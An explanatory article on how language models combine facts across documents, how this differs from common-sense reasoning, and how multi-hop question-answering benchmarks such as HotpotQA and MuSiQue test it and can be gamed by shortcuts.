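# How Language Models Combine Information from Several Sources, and Why It Makes Their Outputs Harder to Verify

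## What it means to combine pieces of information

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often write statements that appear in no single document. Suppose a model has two documents. Document A is a page from a trade register with the entry "Founder of Kestrel Looms: Agnes Pell". Document B is an obituary that gives Agnes Pell's birthplace as Dundee. A user asks about Kestrel Looms, and the model replies that its founder came from Dundee. Neither document contains that statement, but it is reasonable to infer it from the two together.

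A source is a document, passage or record that contains information. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. The reply about Dundee is a combined claim, because it draws on two sources and appears in neither. Reaching it takes two hops, or steps from one known fact to the next. The first goes from the firm to its founder, Agnes Pell, and the second goes from Pell to her birthplace. Pell links the two hops, although the reply never names her. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) called such a link a bridge entity in *HotpotQA*, a set of about 113,000 questions on Wikipedia articles. In one of their example questions, about the birth date of Radiohead's singer and songwriter, the bridge entity is Thom Yorke.

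Researchers define a hop in different ways. *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation* (Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt, 2022) reports that some work counts a move between documents as a hop, while other work counts a move between sections of one long document. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) counts one hop for each distinct document, however much the model takes from it. If the trade register had listed both Pell's firm and her birthplace, the reply would have needed one hop by that count, but two if each reasoning step counted as a hop.

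Mavi and colleagues also offer a formal definition. A question q is multi-hop if there is a set P of at least two pieces of text such that P entails "a answers q". This condition is too weak as written, because if one text entails the answer, that text plus any other entails it too. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) uses a stricter test, under which a question does not count as multi-hop if any single passage answers it in full, or in cases of doubt. Under this test, whether an answer combines information depends on which documents are in the collection. If a third document containing the line "Kestrel's Dundee-born founder" were added, the reply would become a plain lookup.

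One or more sources support a claim when together they give adequate grounds for it. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed a simple test for support in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A set of passages P passes the test for a claim s if an ordinary reader would affirm the sentence "According to P, s". P may contain several passages, and the reader may use some reasoning to combine them. In one of their examples, a passage gives the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that the trilogy consists of those three films, and has to assume that all three figures refer to the cinema versions, which the passage specifies only for the first.

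### Chaining, aggregation and extrapolation

The Kestrel reply is an example of chaining, which joins facts that share an element so that a conclusion follows from them. To check the reply, a person needs both facts and the link between them, which is easy to overlook. If the Agnes Pell in the register and the Agnes Pell in the obituary are two different women, the documents don't support the reply, even though each is accurate.

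Aggregation summarizes many pieces of evidence on one question in a single statement. Suppose a model reads forty letters from mill owners and writes that most of them complained about the noise of Kestrel's looms. Three quoted complaints would do little to verify this, because a checker also has to know how many letters there were and what the others contained. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text*, describe the difference as having to "find all" rather than "find one". In their formal version, the answer is the union of the answers from every passage in the collection, so missing a single passage can change the total. Many search systems give the model a fixed number of top-ranked passages. If there are more relevant passages than that, the model undercounts, and its answer contains no sign of the error.

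In extrapolation, the model draws a conclusion that goes beyond what the sources together establish. For example, three annual reports show that Kestrel opened factories in 1965, 1970 and 1975, and the model writes that it opened another in 1980. A checker can't tell from those three reports whether this is true, and would need new evidence, such as the report for 1980.

Philosophers call inferences of this last sort ampliative, meaning that the conclusion contains more than the premises do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives an example that looks like a chain because its premises share an element: John lives in Chelsea, most people in Chelsea are rich, so John is rich. Both premises could be true while John is poor. Unlike a chain, such an inference can also be weakened by new information that leaves every premise true. Someone who sees Tim and Harry jogging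 together after a terrible row might infer that they are friends again, but the inference loses its force if they turn out to be former business partners with money matters to settle. Documents the model never opened can therefore matter as much to a checker as the ones it cited.

A model can also draw too broad a conclusion from a single source. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models, the newest from early 2025, with the original scientific texts. They looked for summaries that dropped a quantity ("75% of patients" becoming "patients"), changed a result from the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation. The models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing such a broad conclusion as expert-written summaries of the same medical articles.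 The measure is strict, and some readers would consider a change of tense a matter of style. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that generalising is a normal part of science when the evidence warrants it. They measured how summaries departed from their sources and did not judge whether the original papers' own conclusions were warranted.

The division into chaining, aggregation and extrapolation is for convenience, as the literature has no agreed division. Yang and colleagues sorted a sample of their questions by the reasoning required. 42% required the reader to find a bridge entity first, and others required finding the one thing that fits several descriptions, inferring a property through a related entity, or comparing two entities. Philosophers more often divide inference into deduction, induction (from observed frequencies) and abduction (to the best explanation). However, *Wiring the 'Why'*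 (2026), a survey of abduction in language models, notes that many writers treat abduction as part of induction.

According to *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), much statistical reasoning that seems to go beyond the data is deductive once someone writes its assumptions down. The claim about Kestrel in 1980, for example, changes from an extrapolation to a strict deduction if we add the premise "Kestrel opened a factory every five years without exception." But no source contains that premise, so a checker still needs separate evidence for it.

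### Weights and context

A model can take information from two places. One is its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts as the network learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The weights then stay fixed while people use the model. Facts from the training text are spread across the weights, with no label to show which document they came from. The other place is the context, the text the model is given to work with as it writes: the user's question, any pasted documents, and whatever a search system has fetched. Engineers call the combination of search and writing retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

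*Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (Prato, Sodhani and colleagues, 2025) compares the two to open-book and closed-book exams. Deep research agents take the open-book approach furthest. According to *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026), they search the web repeatedly, collect pages as evidence and write a structured report from them. The paper describes reconciling the sources with one another as the main difficulty.

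A model can combine information from a document with information stored in its weights. For example, it may take the founder's name from document A and her birthplace from its weights. Someone who checks the claim against document A alone will find her name but not her birthplace.

What a model learned in training can also conflict with its context, and studies differ on which prevails. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, cites studies in which models ignored the context because it conflicted with what they had learned. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an experiment by Cheng and colleagues that found nearly the reverse. In over 60% of cases, six models disregarded answers they had learned in training when a passage preceded the question, even if the passage was unrelated to it. Which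 one prevails may depend partly on how natural the passage reads. The same paper cites other work in which models followed a fluent but false passage 96% of the time, while a clumsy swap of one name for another exposed the falsehood. So a document's presence in the context doesn't guarantee that the model relied on it.

### Written and unwritten steps

A model can also join facts with or without showing the steps. In a chain of thought, it writes the intermediate steps before the answer, such as "The founder of Kestrel Looms was Agnes Pell. Agnes Pell came from Dundee." In latent reasoning, the steps remain in the network's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes before producing each word.

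*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) uses the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". A model can correctly name Stevie Wonder's mother without mentioning Stevie Wonder himself, which leaves a reader who doubts the answer with no visible intermediate step to check.

A model's hidden states can hold far more information than the words it writes. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) puts the capacity of a written token (a word or part of one) at about 15 bits and that of a hidden state of 2,560 numbers at 40,960 bits, roughly 2,700 times as much. These figures measure capacity, not how much of it a model uses for reasoning, but there is some evidence that it uses a fair amount. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) reviews experiments in which hidden states indicated whether an answer would be correct before the model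 had finished writing out its reasoning. If that holds generally, a chain of thought is still useful to a checker as an argument to test step by step, but it is less reliable as a record of how the model got its answer.

The word "latent" is also used in different ways. Reasoning is usually called latent only if no intermediate step appears in the text. Prato and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any closed-book question, including those where their models first write out the articles they recall.

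A correct answer does not show that the model took these steps. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) defines a shortcut as a way of getting the answer from only part of the question. For example, if most loom makers in the training text came from Dundee, the model could produce "Dundee" from the word "Looms" alone, without identifying the founder.

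### Truth, support and origin

People who ask whether they can trust a combined claim may be asking whether it is true, whether the sources support it, or whether the model reached it from those sources. These questions can have different answers. Suppose the obituary writer made a mistake and Agnes Pell came from Perth. The model's claim is then false, although documents A and B together support it. Suppose also that the model's training data included an article on the firm with the same mistake, and that the model would have answered "Dundee" without any documents. Then the model did not get the claim from the sources it cites.

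Whether an answer is true depends on the facts about the world. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left truth out of their test for support because they thought source quality should be measured separately. A reader can check support by comparing the answer with its sources, but that comparison can't establish the answer's origin, which depends on what happened inside the model to produce it.

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, noticed that researchers were using the word "attribution" for two relationships between a source and an output. They called a source corroborative if it supports the output and contributive if it is training text that influenced the output. *ContextCite* (2024) applies the distinction to documents in the context and includes the case where a model misreads a document and writes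 something false as a result, so the document caused the claim but doesn't support it.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about citations. A model that answers "Berlin" to a question about Germany's capital may have taken the answer from the document it cites. Or it may have drawn the answer from its weights and then found a document to support it, which the paper calls post-rationalization. The text is identical either way. The paper considers a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it, and estimates that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

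Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a smaller, seven-billion-parameter model. The model answered a question from five passages and cited one of them for each sentence. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited, and asked again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. They pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" into the plot summary of a Batman television episode, and the model gave the same answer but cited the summary. The Ledger article still supported the answer, but the episode summary did not.

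The citation moved this way for 14.0% and 14.8% of claims on two sets of Wikipedia questions, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on a set drawn from the wider web. These figures measure how often planted words can move a citation away from a good source, not how often citations mislead in ordinary use. They also don't show whether "Heath Ledger" came from the article or from the weights.

Each hop in a combined claim can have a different origin. The model may have taken Pell's name from document A and her birthplace from its weights, but cited both documents. One way to test this is to delete document B and ask again. If the model still answers "Dundee", it can answer without B, though it may have used B the first time.

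## How combining sources differs from common-sense reasoning

The reply about Agnes Pell joins two facts that a reader can look up. Everyday reasoning often joins a stated fact to something everyone already knows, which researchers call common-sense reasoning. If a friend says she dropped a wine glass on a stone floor, most people conclude that it broke, although they couldn't cite a source for it. Combined claims often depend on common-sense reasoning too.

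### What common sense is

One of the earliest definitions of common sense in artificial intelligence includes combining information. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1959) proposed the advice taker, a program that would hold its knowledge as sentences in a formal language and improve when people told it new ones. He wrote that a program has common sense if it deduces for itself "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" of what it is told and what it already knows. By this definition, a program that reads documents A and B and concludes that Kestrel's founder came from Dundee is using common sense. McCarthy did not distinguish between facts someone has just supplied and facts the program already had.

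Davis and Marcus (2015), in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, put more weight on the knowledge itself. People know without being taught that they can't make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and that sticking a pin in a carrot leaves a hole in the carrot, not the pin. Davis and Marcus describe this knowledge of time, space, objects and other people's minds as largely unverbalized, and they suspect that much of it rarely comes up in writing. For example, few texts mention that a robot waiter should not serve wine in a glass with a dead cockroach at the bottom. They also stress that common-sense conclusions are usually reasonable guesses that could turn out wrong.

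### How well models do on tests of it

For years the best-known test of common-sense reasoning was the Winograd schema, a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large", "it" means the trophy. If "large" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. A program sees one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so guessing gives 50%. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) report in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that no system did much better than chance in a 2016 competition, but that by November 2019 one had reached 90.1% on a standard set of 273 sentences.

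Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom helped create the Winograd schema test, concluded that solving the schemas does not show an ability to reason with common sense. The test's designers had tried to exclude sentences that a program could resolve from word statistics alone. For example, they would exclude a sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. But it was hard to tell which sentences broke this rule, because the answer depends on which body of text is used to count the words.

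Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) built *CommonsenseQA*, a larger test of 12,247 multiple-choice questions. They showed workers a concept such as "river" with three related ones (waterfall, bridge and valley) and asked them to write questions that only one of the three would answer. One worker wrote "Where can I stand on a river to see water falling without getting wet?" The answer is a bridge. The best model in 2018 scored 55.9%, while the majority answer of five people scored 88.9%.

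Models have since caught up. In *General Decision Models* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model scored 91.0% on 200 of these questions, too small a sample to show that it beats people. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) examined 52 tests that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to report their models' progress. Models had mostly passed 80% on the common-sense tests, among others, and the three companies had adopted no new common-sense tests after 2023.

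High scores on common-sense tests may not carry over to other tasks. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran 23 models on four common-sense tests and on eight tasks that also require unstated everyday knowledge. After they allowed for model size and general ability, the test scores consistently predicted performance on only a few of the tasks, most clearly one about characters' false beliefs and one about the physical effects of actions. The scores were poor predictors of how well a model recognized sarcasm. The largest model had 72 billion parameters and none was close to the frontier, so the result may not hold for stronger models.

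Some models that do well on other tasks fail questions that leave a premise unstated. In a popular example from 2026, a user wants to wash a car, lives 100 metres from the car wash and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) tested seven models on six wordings of each of three such scenarios. Six of the models were correct on only 9 of 108 prompts in total, while the seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, was correct on 16 of 18. All seven became more likely to answer "drive" as the distance grew, even though the car has to be there at any distance. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) shows Gemini and DeepSeek making the same mistake and explaining at length why walking 50 metres is more efficient.

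Results on broader collections of trick questions vary. In *BrainBench* (2026), models averaged 40.0% on questions that depend on an unstated physical constraint, though Claude Opus 4.6 reached 73%. On SimpleBench, a set of over 200 questions about space, time and social situations, Claude Fable scored 81.9% and people scored 83.7%. The human score comes from nine participants, so the gap means little. Comparisons with people are also contentious. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better than humans* (2026) argues that an earlier study of language comprehension overestimated people and underestimated models.

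### Where the two differ

The premises of the Kestrel reply are particular facts about one firm and one woman, and somebody wrote each of them down. The advice to drive also starts from a particular fact, that the user wants a clean car. But it needs the general knowledge that a car has to be at the car wash to be cleaned, which the user didn't mention and had no reason to.

The two kinds of reasoning can therefore fail for different reasons. A model that doesn't know where Pell was born needs document B, while one that recommends walking to the car wash probably has the knowledge it needs but fails to apply it. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times under each of several conditions. The model was never right without extra instructions. It was right 30% of the time when given details about the user's car and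 where it was parked, and 85% of the time when told to set out the situation and the task before answering. This was one small experiment on one model, so it only suggests that stating the goal helps more than supplying facts.

Common sense is also harder to cite. Talmor and colleagues searched the web for each question together with each possible answer, and gave a reading model up to 500 snippets from the results. The model scored 32.0%, no better than some similar models that were given no snippets. The researchers thought this suggested that the snippets contained little useful information, though a stronger model might have extracted more from them.

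Some researchers have tried to write the missing knowledge down. Davis and Marcus describe Cyc, a project that Doug Lenat began in 1984 to encode 400 encyclopedia articles and the background knowledge a reader would need to understand them. He expected it to take ten years. By 2012 its public version held about two million facts, mostly about which things belong to which categories. Davis and Marcus think its developers had quietly dropped the original goal long before then.

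The conclusions also differ in strength. Many common-sense conclusions hold only by default, unless something cancels them. Davis and Marcus give the example of a program that stores "can fly" as a default property of birds. If the program is told that a neighbour keeps a bird called Pip, it infers that Pip can fly. If it is then told that Pip is a penguin, it has to withdraw that conclusion, as with the inference that Tim and Harry were friends again. Logicians call this non-monotonic reasoning, because a new premise can remove an old conclusion, which can't happen in a strict deduction.

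However, common sense and combining sources don't differ in how strictly their conclusions follow. Davis and Marcus point out that if Mozart was born before Beethoven and died younger, then he died first. That is ordinary common sense, but it must be true if both premises are. The claim that Kestrel opened a factory in 1980 came entirely from annual reports, yet it could easily be wrong.

Finally, the two differ in who can check them. Anyone with documents A and B can check the Kestrel reply, even someone who knows nothing about looms. To check the advice to drive, a person needs no documents but must share the knowledge behind it. Such knowledge varies between people more than one might expect. One Winograd schema concerns Bob, who paid for Charlie's college education and feels hurt that Charlie acts as though it never happened. Kocijan and colleagues note that this schema might not work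 as well in cultures where college is nearly free. On CommonsenseQA, even the majority answer of five people differed from the intended answer about one time in nine.

### A combined claim with an unstated premise

A single claim can depend on both documents and common sense. Suppose document C is Agnes Pell's diary, which records that she boarded the night train from Dundee to London on 14 January 1963. Document D is the railway timetable, which lists that train as due in London at 7.15 the next morning. A model writes that Pell was in London by 7.15 on 15 January, and cites both documents. Its conclusion needs three premises:

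1. Pell boarded the night train on 14 January (document C).
2. The train was due in London at 7.15 (document D).
3. The train ran on time, and Pell stayed on it (no source).

A checker who follows the citations will find the journey in the diary and the arrival time in the timetable, as cited. The third premise has no citation, so nothing prompts the checker to look at it.

Checking the whole claim against both documents may not expose the assumption that the train ran on time either. Many readers would make that assumption without noticing, so the claim would probably pass Rashkin and colleagues' test for support. Software trained on such readers' judgments could also accept claims that rest on unstated assumptions.

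Suppose a newspaper from 15 January reports that snow held the night train at York until noon. The diary and the timetable would still be accurate, but the claim would be false. As with Pip the penguin, the new fact removes the assumption that connected the stated premises to the conclusion, without contradicting either premise.

### Questions that hide their steps

StrategyQA, a set of 2,780 yes-or-no questions, makes the distinction harder to draw. Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?*, and its questions don't mention the steps needed to answer them. Answering the title question takes three steps: finding out when Aristotle lived, finding out when the laptop was invented, and comparing the dates. The wording "Was Aristotle alive when the laptop was invented?" would reveal these steps. Other questions ask whether it would be common to find a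 penguin in Miami, or whether one can spot helium.

These look like common-sense questions that most people would answer without looking anything up. Geva and colleagues also had workers break each question into steps and search Wikipedia for paragraphs that answered them. For 88.3% of the questions, the workers together found evidence for every step that needed it. Someone could therefore answer "no, Aristotle did not use a laptop" from common sense, or present the same answer as a combined claim with citations.

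The figure overstates how much of everyday reasoning Wikipedia covers, because Geva and colleagues wanted questions that Wikipedia could answer. It also depends on pooling several workers' efforts. When experts reviewed the paragraphs that a single worker had chosen for each of 100 questions, they found enough evidence for 79 of the questions.

Even when every fact in an answer has a source, the answer still depends on a premise without one. Wikipedia can provide the dates of Aristotle's life and the laptop's invention, but the answer also assumes that nobody can use a machine before it is invented. Geva and colleagues treated the last step as a logical operation and did not ask for a paragraph to support it. The assumption about the laptop is very safe, but a list of cited steps could also leave out the much less safe assumption about the night train.

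People also answered the questions partly from memory. Geva and colleagues answered 100 of the questions with access to Wikipedia and got 87% right. They averaged 1.25 searches per question, fewer than the number of steps that needed evidence.

### What textual entailment allows

Another difficulty is that many researchers define support as textual entailment. By the usual definition, one text entails another if a person reading the first would typically infer that the second is most likely true. "Most likely" allows conclusions that hold only by default, and the reader also brings background knowledge. The diary and the timetable therefore entail that Pell was in London by 7.15 under this definition, though not in strict logic.

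The overlap with common sense is to be expected, because Talmor and colleagues adapted their list of the skills that CommonsenseQA requires from one by LoBue and Yates, who had studied the common-sense knowledge needed to recognize textual entailment. The list includes knowledge of where things are usually found, what causes what, and what a thing is for.

A loose definition of entailment is useful because ordinary writing leaves so much out. Under a strict definition, a news report would entail very little beyond its own sentences. But the loose definition also affects what counts as combining sources. Mavi and colleagues define multi-hop questions in terms of entailment, so if entailment includes what a reader would naturally assume, a question can count as multi-hop even when its texts leave out a premise that the answer needs.

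### A difference in kind or of degree

One argument that combining sources differs in kind from common-sense reasoning is that a checker can work through the short list of premises a combined claim cites, but has no such list of background assumptions. The train claim relies on there having been no snow on the line, no strike and no breakdown, and on Pell not getting off at York to see a friend. Nobody could list every such assumption in advance, and the history of Cyc suggests that even a large, long-running effort to record general background knowledge falls well short.

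Almost every combined claim depends on such assumptions. Even the Kestrel reply depends on the assumptions that both documents refer to the same Agnes Pell and that the "Dundee" in the obituary is the city in Scotland. A reader also needs common sense just to understand a single source. If the obituary says that Pell replaced her sister at the mill because she was ill, a reader has to infer that the sister was ill, much as in a Winograd schema. If every claim that mixes documents with assumptions counted as common-sense reasoning, almost no combined claims would be left to contrast with it.

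On one view, common-sense reasoning is combining sources without citing all of them, so the two differ only in degree. McCarthy's definition fits this view because it covers both what a program is told and what it already knows. A premise such as "penguins live in cold places" also counts as common sense only until someone cites an encyclopedia for it, as the StrategyQA workers did for thousands of steps. *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning* (Davis, 2017) surveys a long line of research on writing everyday knowledge as logical statements, which a program can then use like any other premise.

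But a source for a general rule doesn't show that the rule held in a particular case. Suppose a railway report says that 95% of night trains that winter ran on time. A model could cite it for the third premise, and the claim about Pell would still be false if her train was stuck at York. Supporting the claim would take either a record of her train or a judgement that nothing unusual happened that night, which again relies on common sense.

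Both replies are convincing, and they are compatible if the distinction applies to premises rather than whole claims. Nearly every combined claim contains some common sense, so sorting claims into two groups achieves little. Sorting the premises of a single claim is more useful, because a checker can look up a cited fact but has to notice an unstated assumption before questioning it. Documents C and D fully support the statement that Pell boarded a train due in London at 7.15. If the model goes further and says she was in London by then, it can state the assumption by adding "if the train ran on time", so that the checker knows to look for a record of when the train arrived.

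## How multi-hop reasoning is tested

Most tests of multi-hop reasoning use questions with short factual answers, such as a name or a date, because a program can grade thousands of them. Long reports that combine dozens of documents are much harder to grade. The best-known tests draw on Wikipedia, where linked articles provide many pairs of facts that a question can combine.

### How a multi-hop question is built

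Welbl, Stenetorp and Riedel (2017), in *Constructing Datasets for Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Across Documents*, wrote a program to generate the WikiHop questions. They started from Wikidata, a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Hanging Gardens of Mumbai, country, India). Deleting the object turns this fact into the question of which country the gardens are in. Welbl and colleagues dropped every question whose answer appeared in the article about its subject. Their program then followed links from that article to others, in chains of up to three documents, and collected the countries named in them. The article on the gardens mentions Mumbai and the Arabian Sea. The Mumbai article names India, while the Arabian Sea article names India, Pakistan, Iran and Somalia. A model receives all these documents in random order and has to pick the right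 country from a list.

Welbl and colleagues used the same method on biomedical abstracts to create a second set, MedHop, about drug interactions. In one example, one abstract links the drug leuprolide to a protein, and another links the drug triptorelin to the same protein. The intended answer is that the two drugs interact. They took that answer from a drug database because the abstracts make an interaction likely but don't establish it.

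Crowd workers wrote the questions in HotpotQA. Yang and colleagues showed them two paragraphs, one of which linked to the other, and asked for a question that needed both. One worker saw a paragraph about an album by the band Malfunkshun, whose singer Andrew Wood later joined Mother Love Bone. From the other paragraph, on Mother Love Bone, the worker learned that Wood died days before the band's first album, *Apple*, was due out. The worker asked for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before *Apple* came out. Workers also marked the sentences a reader would need to answer the question, five in this case.

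Other HotpotQA questions compare two things. Yang and colleagues preferred "Are Iron Maiden and AC/DC from the same country?" to "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?", because a reader could answer the second from an article on Iron Maiden alone.

Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, returned to Wikidata for 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of 192,606 questions that a program made by filling in templates. Some of the questions hide a hop. "Who is the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter?" mentions only one relation, but the articles give only parents. The 7th Earl's article names the 6th Earl as his father, and the 6th Earl's article names the 5th. The program joined the two facts with a rule, one of 28 that Ho and colleagues had checked by hand:

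father(a, b) ∧ father(b, c) ⇒ grandfather(a, c)

As *ConRAG* (2026) points out, the wording of such a question gives no hint of the bridge entity.

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, worked from the bottom up. They took single-hop questions from five existing datasets and joined two of them whenever the answer to one was a named entity that appeared in the other. Crowd workers then rewrote each combination as a single question. There are about 25,000 in all, with two to four hops each. One of them asks for the year in which Napoleon occupied the city where the mother of the woman who introduced Louis XVI style at court died. It has four hops:

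1. Who brought Louis XVI style to the court? Marie Antoinette.
2. Who was Marie Antoinette's mother? Maria Theresa.
3. In which city did Maria Theresa die? Vienna.
4. When did Napoleon occupy Vienna? 1805.

Each answer becomes part of the next question, so there are three bridge entities, none of which appears in the combined question. Other MuSiQue questions branch, which means that some steps can be answered independently before their answers are combined. In one, a model must work out that "McDonaldization" is named after McDonald's and, separately, that the village of Horndean is in England. It then needs both answers to find out when the first McDonald's opened in England.

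### Answering without joining facts

Researchers often grade short answers by F1, which measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the expected answer. F1 is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of the model's words that are in the expected answer, and the share of the expected words that the model gave. If the expected answer is "President Barack Obama", then "Barack Obama" scores 0.8, usually written as 80.

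In 2018, Yang and colleagues' model scored 59.0 on HotpotQA, while people scored 91.4. On WikiHop, the best early model picked the right option 54.5% of the time, compared with 85.0% for people. These scores are now only of historical interest, but other researchers soon found flaws in the questions that still matter for interpreting newer scores.

*Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) tested HotpotQA with a model that could not combine paragraphs. Each question comes with two paragraphs that a reader should need and eight irrelevant ones, called distractors. The model read each paragraph separately and took its answer from the one that looked most promising. It scored 67.1, less than three points below the best published model at the time.

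One question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a Congolese nature reserve protects. The reader is meant to identify the animal as the bonobo, then find its former name, "pygmy chimpanzee". But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so the reader can find the name there without knowing anything about the reserve.

People could use such shortcuts too. Graduate students scored 87.4 on a sample of bridge questions with all ten paragraphs, and a second group scored 82.1 with one of the two necessary paragraphs missing. Min and colleagues sorted 100 bridge questions by hand and judged that only 27 required multi-hop reasoning. Of the rest, 35 had weak distractors (like the bonobo question), 26 contained details that a reader could ignore, 8 needed only one fact, and 4 had faulty answers. Yang and colleagues had estimated that about 6% of their questions needed only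 one paragraph. The two estimates differ partly because Min and colleagues looked only at bridge questions and took the distractors into account.

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, got a similar result with a model that scored each sentence separately. The model picked a sentence containing the answer for 57% of HotpotQA questions and 66% of WikiHop questions, compared with 5% to 7% for random choice. One question asks where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. The bridge entity is the Oberoi Group, but the sentence that gives the answer, Delhi, also contains "Oberoi", "hotel company" and "head office", so a model can find it by matching words. Picking the right sentence is easier than answering the question, so these figures probably overstate how many questions a model could answer this way.

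They also trained a model on WikiHop that was given the question and the options but no documents. It was right 59.7% of the time, compared with 56.0% for one published system that used the documents, and was about five percentage points below the best published system. The options alone may have been enough to identify many of the answers. In a question about a person's employer, for example, only one of the options was an organization.

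Welbl and colleagues had already removed some of these clues. For instance, if the article on London was among the documents, the answer was likely to be the United Kingdom. A model that relied on such patterns could have scored 74.6%, so they cut the training set from about 528,000 questions to about 44,000. Chen and Durrett's result suggests that other clues remained.

Better distractors made HotpotQA only a somewhat better test of multi-hop reasoning. When Min and colleagues replaced the original distractors with paragraphs that their model was likely to mistake for ones containing the answer, its score fell from 67.1 to 46.8. But after they retrained it with the new distractors, its score recovered to 60.1, even though it still did not combine paragraphs.

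### How MuSiQue blocks shortcuts

Trivedi and colleagues explain the problem with simple probability. Suppose a model answers each hop correctly with probability p, independently of the others. If it works through all k hops, it answers the whole question correctly with probability at most pᵏ. If it can instead guess the last hop correctly without the earlier answers, with probability r, that probability stays the same however many hops come before.

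For example, if p is 0.8 and r is 0.5, working through a two-hop question succeeds more often than the shortcut, at 64%, but working through a four-hop question succeeds only 41% of the time, which is less often than the shortcut. Adding hops to a question can therefore encourage guessing unless r is very low.

To lower r, Trivedi and colleagues trained models on single-hop questions with the previous answer blanked out, such as "When did Napoleon occupy ___?" If a model could still find the answer among ten paragraphs, they dropped the question. They kept only 26.5% of these later-hop questions. They also dropped first-hop questions that a model could answer without any documents.

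MuSiQue also made the distractors harder to dismiss. Each question comes with 20 paragraphs, and the distractors among them answer other single-hop questions in the collection. MuSiQue also split the questions so that no single-hop question, answer or supporting paragraph in the training set appeared in the test set. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) nevertheless excluded 22 of MuSiQue's nearly 20,000 training questions because they matched a question or sub-question in the development set.

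Trivedi and colleagues then trained models that lacked some of the information they should have needed, and compared their F1 scores on three datasets:

| What the model or person saw | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Question only | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| Paragraphs only | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Everything (people) | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |

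The figures for 2WikiMultiHopQA are the most surprising, since a model scored 50.1 without being given the question. Ho and colleagues had found that a single-hop model scored 8.7 points lower on their questions than on HotpotQA. They concluded that many of their questions required several hops, but the table suggests that many others can be answered without them.

The safeguards in MuSiQue clearly worked. Without the blanking test, the one-paragraph model would have scored 59.2 instead of 32.0. With an ordinary random split between training and test questions, it would have scored 85.1. But 32.0 is still substantial, given that the best model with access to all the paragraphs scored only 49.8 on the same questions.

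The blanking test also depends on the models that Trivedi and colleagues used in 2021. A current model can probably answer "When did Napoleon occupy Vienna?" and many of the other hops from its weights. It might then combine facts it already knew instead of facts from the documents, so a high score on MuSiQue is weaker evidence of careful reading today than it was in 2021.

A stricter version, MuSiQue-Full, pairs each question with a second copy that lacks the information for one hop. The model earns credit only if it answers the complete copy and identifies the other as unanswerable. Under this rule, the one-paragraph model fell from 35.7 to 2.3, which suggests it had rarely detected whether the earlier facts were present. The best model with access to everything fell from 52.3 to 34.8.

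### When the model has to search

Another way to deal with weak distractors is to make the model search a large collection. Only one of the ten paragraphs in the bonobo question describes an animal, but Wikipedia describes thousands of animals. HotpotQA has a version in which a system has to find the right paragraphs among more than five million. Yang and colleagues' model scored 34.4 on this version, compared with 59.0 when it had only ten paragraphs to search.

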